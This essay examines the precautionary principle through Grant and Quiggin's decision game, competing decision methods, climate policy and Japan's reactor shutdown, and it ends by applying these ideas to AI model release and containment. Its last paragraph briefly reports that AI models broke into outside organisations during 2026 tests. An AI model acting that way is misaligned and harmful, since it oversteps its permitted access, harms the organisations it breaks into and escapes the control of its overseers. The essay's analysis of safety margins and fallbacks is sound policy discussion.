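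In Grant and Quiggin's game, the same project may also cause damage of 400 that she has never thought of. Earlier, an even chance of a high-damage world made approval worth −11 instead of 8. Now let that chance be q, and suppose that for a cost of 1 she can commission a study that reveals which kind of world she is in. After the study she would approve the project only in a low-damage world. The average values of her choices are

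- approve at once: 10 − 0.1 × [400q + 20(1 − q)] = 8 − 38q
- refuse: 0
- study first: 8(1 − q) − 1 = 7 − 8q.

| Chance of a high-damage world (q) | Approve at once | Refuse | Study first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 7 | Approve |
| 1% | 7.6 | 0 | 6.9 | Approve |
| 10% | 4.2 | 0 | 6.2 | Study |
| 50% | −11 | 0 | 3 | Study |
| 90% | −26.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Refuse |

Studying is the best of the three options when q is between about 3 per cent and 87.5 per cent. If the only options were approving at once and refusing, refusing would be better when q is above about 21 per cent.

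Under the strong rule, she must refuse without a study, because a study that found the severe hazard would leave her with a loss of 1, while refusing at once would leave her with zero. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse that a rule meant for people who lack understanding should stop them from gaining it. The modified rule allows her to study first, since she can lose at most 1 and expects to gain 7 if there is no surprise. Grant and Quiggin prove that a fallback of this kind always beats the strong rule if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. Here it does so over a much wider range of probabilities, because the possible gain is seven times the possible loss.

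These results depend on the study being accurate. If it misses the severe hazard half the time, she will sometimes approve a project worth −30 on average. Studying first is then worth only 7 − 23q, which is better than refusing only if q is below about 30 per cent.

### Choosing without knowing q

The decision-maker doesn't know q, or even that damage of 400 is possible, so she can't draw up the table. By her own figures, approval is worth 8, a study followed by approval is worth 7, and refusal is worth 0. She can see that if she has missed nothing, the modified rule will leave her 1 worse off and the strong rule 8 worse off, but she can't see how much loss either rule would prevent.

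The value of precaution depends on the size of the missing harm as well as its probability. If the severe damage is H, studying beats approving at once when

q × (0.1H − 10) > 1.

The study is worth its cost only if q is above 10 per cent when H is 200, 3.3 per cent when H is 400, or about 1.1 per cent when H is 1,000. If H is 100 or less, the study is never worth its cost, because she would have no reason to refuse the project even in a high-damage world.

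A defender of expected utility could say that anyone who pays for the study is acting as if q and H were large enough to satisfy this inequality, and would do better to state and defend those numbers. Grant and Quiggin think past surprises can't supply such probabilities, so they suggest judging a rule by how well it has worked in similar decisions. But if five out of a hundred similar projects had severe surprises, q could also be estimated from that record at roughly 5 per cent, and with H at 400 the calculation would support a study too. The two approaches differ most when no such record exists, since there is then no estimate of q to use in the calculation and no evidence that the rule works.

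The modified rule has an advantage in that situation, because not knowing q matters much less to someone who studies first. Whatever q is, an accurate study leaves her at most 1 worse off on average than the best choice in the table. Refusing could leave her 8 worse off, and approving at once could leave her 30 worse off. She therefore has a good reason to study first even without an estimate of q, as long as the study is cheap, safe and likely to reveal the problem. If no such study exists, the right choice between approving and refusing again depends on whether q is above 21 per cent.

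### Making the developer look

Grant and Quiggin also consider a developer who needs a regulator's approval for the project. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit of 10 and other people suffer any damage. If the regulator approves projects unless someone has shown that they are dangerous, the developer gets 10 without a study and at most 9 with one. So he won't commission a study, even if he suspects it would find a danger.

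A regulator who refuses unstudied projects changes the developer's incentives. The developer now gets nothing unless he pays for a study, which leaves him with 9 if it finds no severe hazard and a loss of 1 if it does. If q is the chance that it finds one, he gets 9 − 10q on average, so he will pay for the study unless q is above 90 per cent. This is perhaps the most practical argument for moving the burden of proof to the developer, because the regulator doesn't have to know q to get him to study the hazard.

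In the model, the regulator sees whatever the study finds. A real developer may choose the consultants and their methods, and he gains 10 from a clean report. The regulator would need some way to check the work. Otherwise, the burden of proof would lead him to commission reassuring studies that give her very little information.

### Other cautious methods

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* gave axioms for the multiple-priors model, which needs a range of probabilities and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across it. Suppose the decision-maker has now heard of the severe damage and thinks q is between 1 and 50 per cent. The lowest values are −11 for approval, 0 for refusal and 3 for studying first, so she commissions the study. The advice depends entirely on the top of the range. If q could be as high as 90 per cent, the lowest value for the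 study is −0.2 and she refuses.

The method doesn't protect her from anything she hasn't thought of. If she knows only about the damage of 20, and thinks its probability could be anything from 5 to 30 per cent, the lowest expected value of approval is 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so she approves at once, as she would with a single distribution.

In *What Makes A Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose *robust satisficing* for decisions under severe uncertainty. People first decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the game, its advice depends on what counts as good enough.

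| Lowest acceptable average value | Approve at once is acceptable if | Refuse is acceptable if | Study first is acceptable if | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q is at most 21% | Always | q is at most 87.5% | Refuse |
| 3 | q is at most 13% | Never | q is at most 50% | Study |
| 7.5 | q is at most 1.3% | Never | Never | Approve |

A person who follows this method can therefore be very cautious or very bold, depending on her target. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, also ask whether the method relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. With a target of 0, the method favours refusal because refusing is acceptable even when q is above 87.5 per cent, but this is a reason to refuse only if such a high q is a serious possibility. They also ask why she should settle for a good-enough outcome when she could look for the best option and still take robustness into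 account.

Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, thinks that precaution requires robustness from scientists, and that nobody should treat the precautionary principle as a decision rule. He cites the philosopher Martin Peterson's proof that several simple versions of the principle conflict with ordinary principles of rational choice. Under one version, people should avoid whichever act is more likely to be fatal. Suppose an operation has a 1.1 per cent chance of killing a patient and otherwise cures her, while a drug has a 1 per cent chance of killing her and rarely cures anyone. This rule requires choosing the drug, because it doesn't let a large benefit make up for a tiny increase in danger. Grant and Quiggin's strong rule has a similar problem. It would rule out a project with a benefit of 10,000 if experience suggested that an unconsidered loss might be larger, however unlikely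 such a loss was.

Sprenger's main example is the Sumatran rhinoceros. In the 1980s, conservation scientists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Policymakers adopted captive breeding, which had the highest expected utility, and the results were disastrous. A later team that included Ben-Haim asked how wrong the original estimates could be before each option became unacceptable. Captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right, and the new reserve was better if they could be further off.

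That analysis came after the failure, so it doesn't show that the method would usually have improved conservation decisions. It also starts from the original estimates and tests how far they can move. Sprenger accepts the criticism that this gives little protection if those estimates were grossly wrong, the kind of error that worries Quiggin. When several models are available, Sprenger proposes that policymakers allow a hazard only if models with quite different structures agree that it may be negligible. This would catch an omission that some models avoid, but not one they all share.

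### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects to any version of the precautionary principle that demands strict regulation whenever there is a plausible risk of harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this strong version gives no guidance because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. He does not object to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration.

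One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, leaving the limit at 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But the expense could also cause deaths, because it would leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some economists estimate one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the stricter limit. Other estimates run as high as $50 million per death, which would mean about four. Higher water bills might also push some households onto private wells that contain more arsenic. If precaution means taking no step that might kill people, it rules out both limits.

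Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to work only because people notice some risks and ignore others. They pay more attention to the risk that a new technology will poison people than to the risk that people will die because a medicine arrives too late. Many also wrongly assume that natural things are safe.

Grant and Quiggin accept that their principle may permit nothing when there is no secure option, so they apply it only where one exists. Quiggin had also limited the principle in 2007 to cases where bad surprises are likely. In those cases, he asked for reasonable grounds to believe that a course of action will be harmless. A secure option can cause harm as long as it brings no bad surprises, which answers part of Sunstein's objection. If the council refuses the warehouse, it loses $3 million a year in income, but it knows that in advance.

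The reply also makes the principle apply much less often. Neither arsenic limit is clearly secure, so the rule doesn't apply to them. In other cases, refusal may look secure because nobody has looked for its surprises. In the game, Grant and Quiggin set the value of refusal at zero. Suppose refusing the project would leave people exposed to some unrecognised danger, perhaps because they keep using an older machine, and that this lowers the value of refusal by 10 on average, to −10. Refusal then beats approval only when q is above about 47 per cent, instead of 21. Someone who applies the strong rule therefore has to examine both options equally carefully.

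### Which climate policy is the innovation

Quiggin's main example is climate policy, where people disagree about which option counts as the innovation. A limit on emissions would be new for a company that burns coal, but doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would also be new. In 2004 Quiggin settled this by asking which option has consequences that people understand less well, and concluded that it was continuing as usual.

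By 2013 Quiggin was defining the status quo as the choice free of surprises, if there is one. On that definition, a policy can be the "status quo" even if no country has adopted it. He argued that economists understand fairly well what happens when a carbon price raises fuel prices, whereas rising temperatures might release methane, cause more forest fires or shut down ocean currents. He estimated that cutting emissions by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2050 would cost 1.8 to 4.2 per cent of national income.

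He also used the fallback condition to choose a target. If the world stabilised greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent and then had a bad surprise, it might respond with rapid cuts, large-scale tree planting or particles that reflect sunlight. He guessed that such measures could eventually lower the effective concentration by up to 100 parts per million, to a level of 350 that scientists generally considered safe. From 550, the same measures would reach only 450. The rule therefore favours the lower target even for someone who can't estimate the probability of a surprise. For the same reason, he prefers tradable permits to a fixed carbon tax. Permits limit emissions but let the cost vary, and he thinks surprises in emissions, which a tax would allow, would be worse than surprises in cost.

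Quiggin's argument is weakest in its confidence about cost. No large economy had ever cut its emissions by 90 per cent, so his cost figure is itself a formal estimate for something nobody had tried, and by his own hypothesis it should be too optimistic. He answers that the cost stays small even if people respond much less to prices than he assumed. Forecasts for solar power also erred in the opposite direction, making the transition look too expensive. Quiggin admits that the emergency measures would be costly and might have unforeseen side effects, so they may not meet his own requirement that the cost of the fallback be known in advance.

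Still, his conclusion can hold even if stabilisation isn't perfectly secure, but the surprises from cutting emissions must be smaller and easier to reverse than those from continuing to emit. That is plausible, because a government can abolish a carbon price much faster than anyone can remove the emitted gas from the atmosphere. But judging this means comparing how bad the two sets of surprises are likely to be, which is close to what an expected-utility analyst would do with rough numbers.

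### Japan's reactors

Precaution can itself cause harm, as Japan's response to the Fukushima accident of 2011 suggests. The country's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and utilities burned fossil fuels instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity prices rose as a result, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather.

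Neidell and colleagues concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. In a summary of the research, they put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130, for a total of 1,362. Extending their estimates to the whole country, they said that deaths from higher prices had probably passed that total within four years, a rate of about 340 a year.

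This effect is small in a country where well over a million people die each year, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. The method treats the price rise as a result of the shutdown, but world fuel prices were also high in those years. The government was also urging people to save electricity, which could have led some of them to heat their homes less whatever the price. The abstract of the later journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still reports more deaths in cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

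That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. Running about 50 reactors for four years would have added about 200 reactor-years. At the historical rate of one core-damage accident in 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of another accident would have been about 1 in 15. If such an accident had killed as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown prevented about 90 deaths on average, and fewer than 300 even at three times the historical accident rate. If the estimate of deaths from higher prices is roughly right, the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented. The difference would be smaller if another accident might have been much worse, and counting only deaths leaves out the land and homes that people would have lost.

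The case supports Sunstein's point, which Grant and Quiggin's model leaves out, that precautions can themselves cause harm. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident itself came from the evacuation, although without it radiation would presumably have done more harm. Closing the reactors also looked safe but had unexpected consequences. The shutdown had a fallback, however, because Japan could restart reactors once it understood those consequences, and it began doing so in 2015. The modified rule would therefore have allowed a temporary shutdown while engineers checked the plants, but it gives much less support to keeping them closed afterwards.

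### "Cannot rule out" and the release of AI models

Some AI developers now apply a form of the burden of proof. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. The company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. In September, it placed the model at that level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, and it began a limited release soon afterwards.

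Under an ordinary burden of proof, OpenAI would have waited for evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose extra controls cost 1 unit, and a dangerous model without them would do 100 units of damage on average. The controls are worthwhile if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, so a developer who waits until danger is more likely than not will act far too late. In this case, an expected-utility calculation and a precautionary rule lead to the same decision. The later designation is consistent with the earlier caution but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same company made both judgements. The phrase "cannot rule out" would also apply to every model if taken literally, and it remains vague until someone specifies how small a chance counts as ruling something out.

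The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a safety margin instead. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and must leave a margin when they decide whether a model meets them. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which makes the margin similar to the corrections that defenders of expected utility recommend. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring it and hardly any record of past failures, whereas engineers can measure a cable's margin in tonnes and compare it with records of cables that broke.

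Grant and Quiggin's modified rule also requires a fallback, and whether one exists depends on how a company releases its model. If customers use the model on the company's own computers, the company can restrict it or switch it off, which stops further harm but can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. Once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people can keep copies and no one can recall them all. The same is true if someone steals the weights.

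Releasing a model to a few users first resembles the study in the game if problems show up while they are small. A trial with 1 per cent of users limits the loss if they would cause about 1 per cent of the harm, but it might be nearly as dangerous as a full release if a single user could cause most of the harm. Even testing before release isn't always safe, since the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests. In the game, studying first could never lose more than 1. A developer can count on a similar limit only if it can contain the model while studying it.
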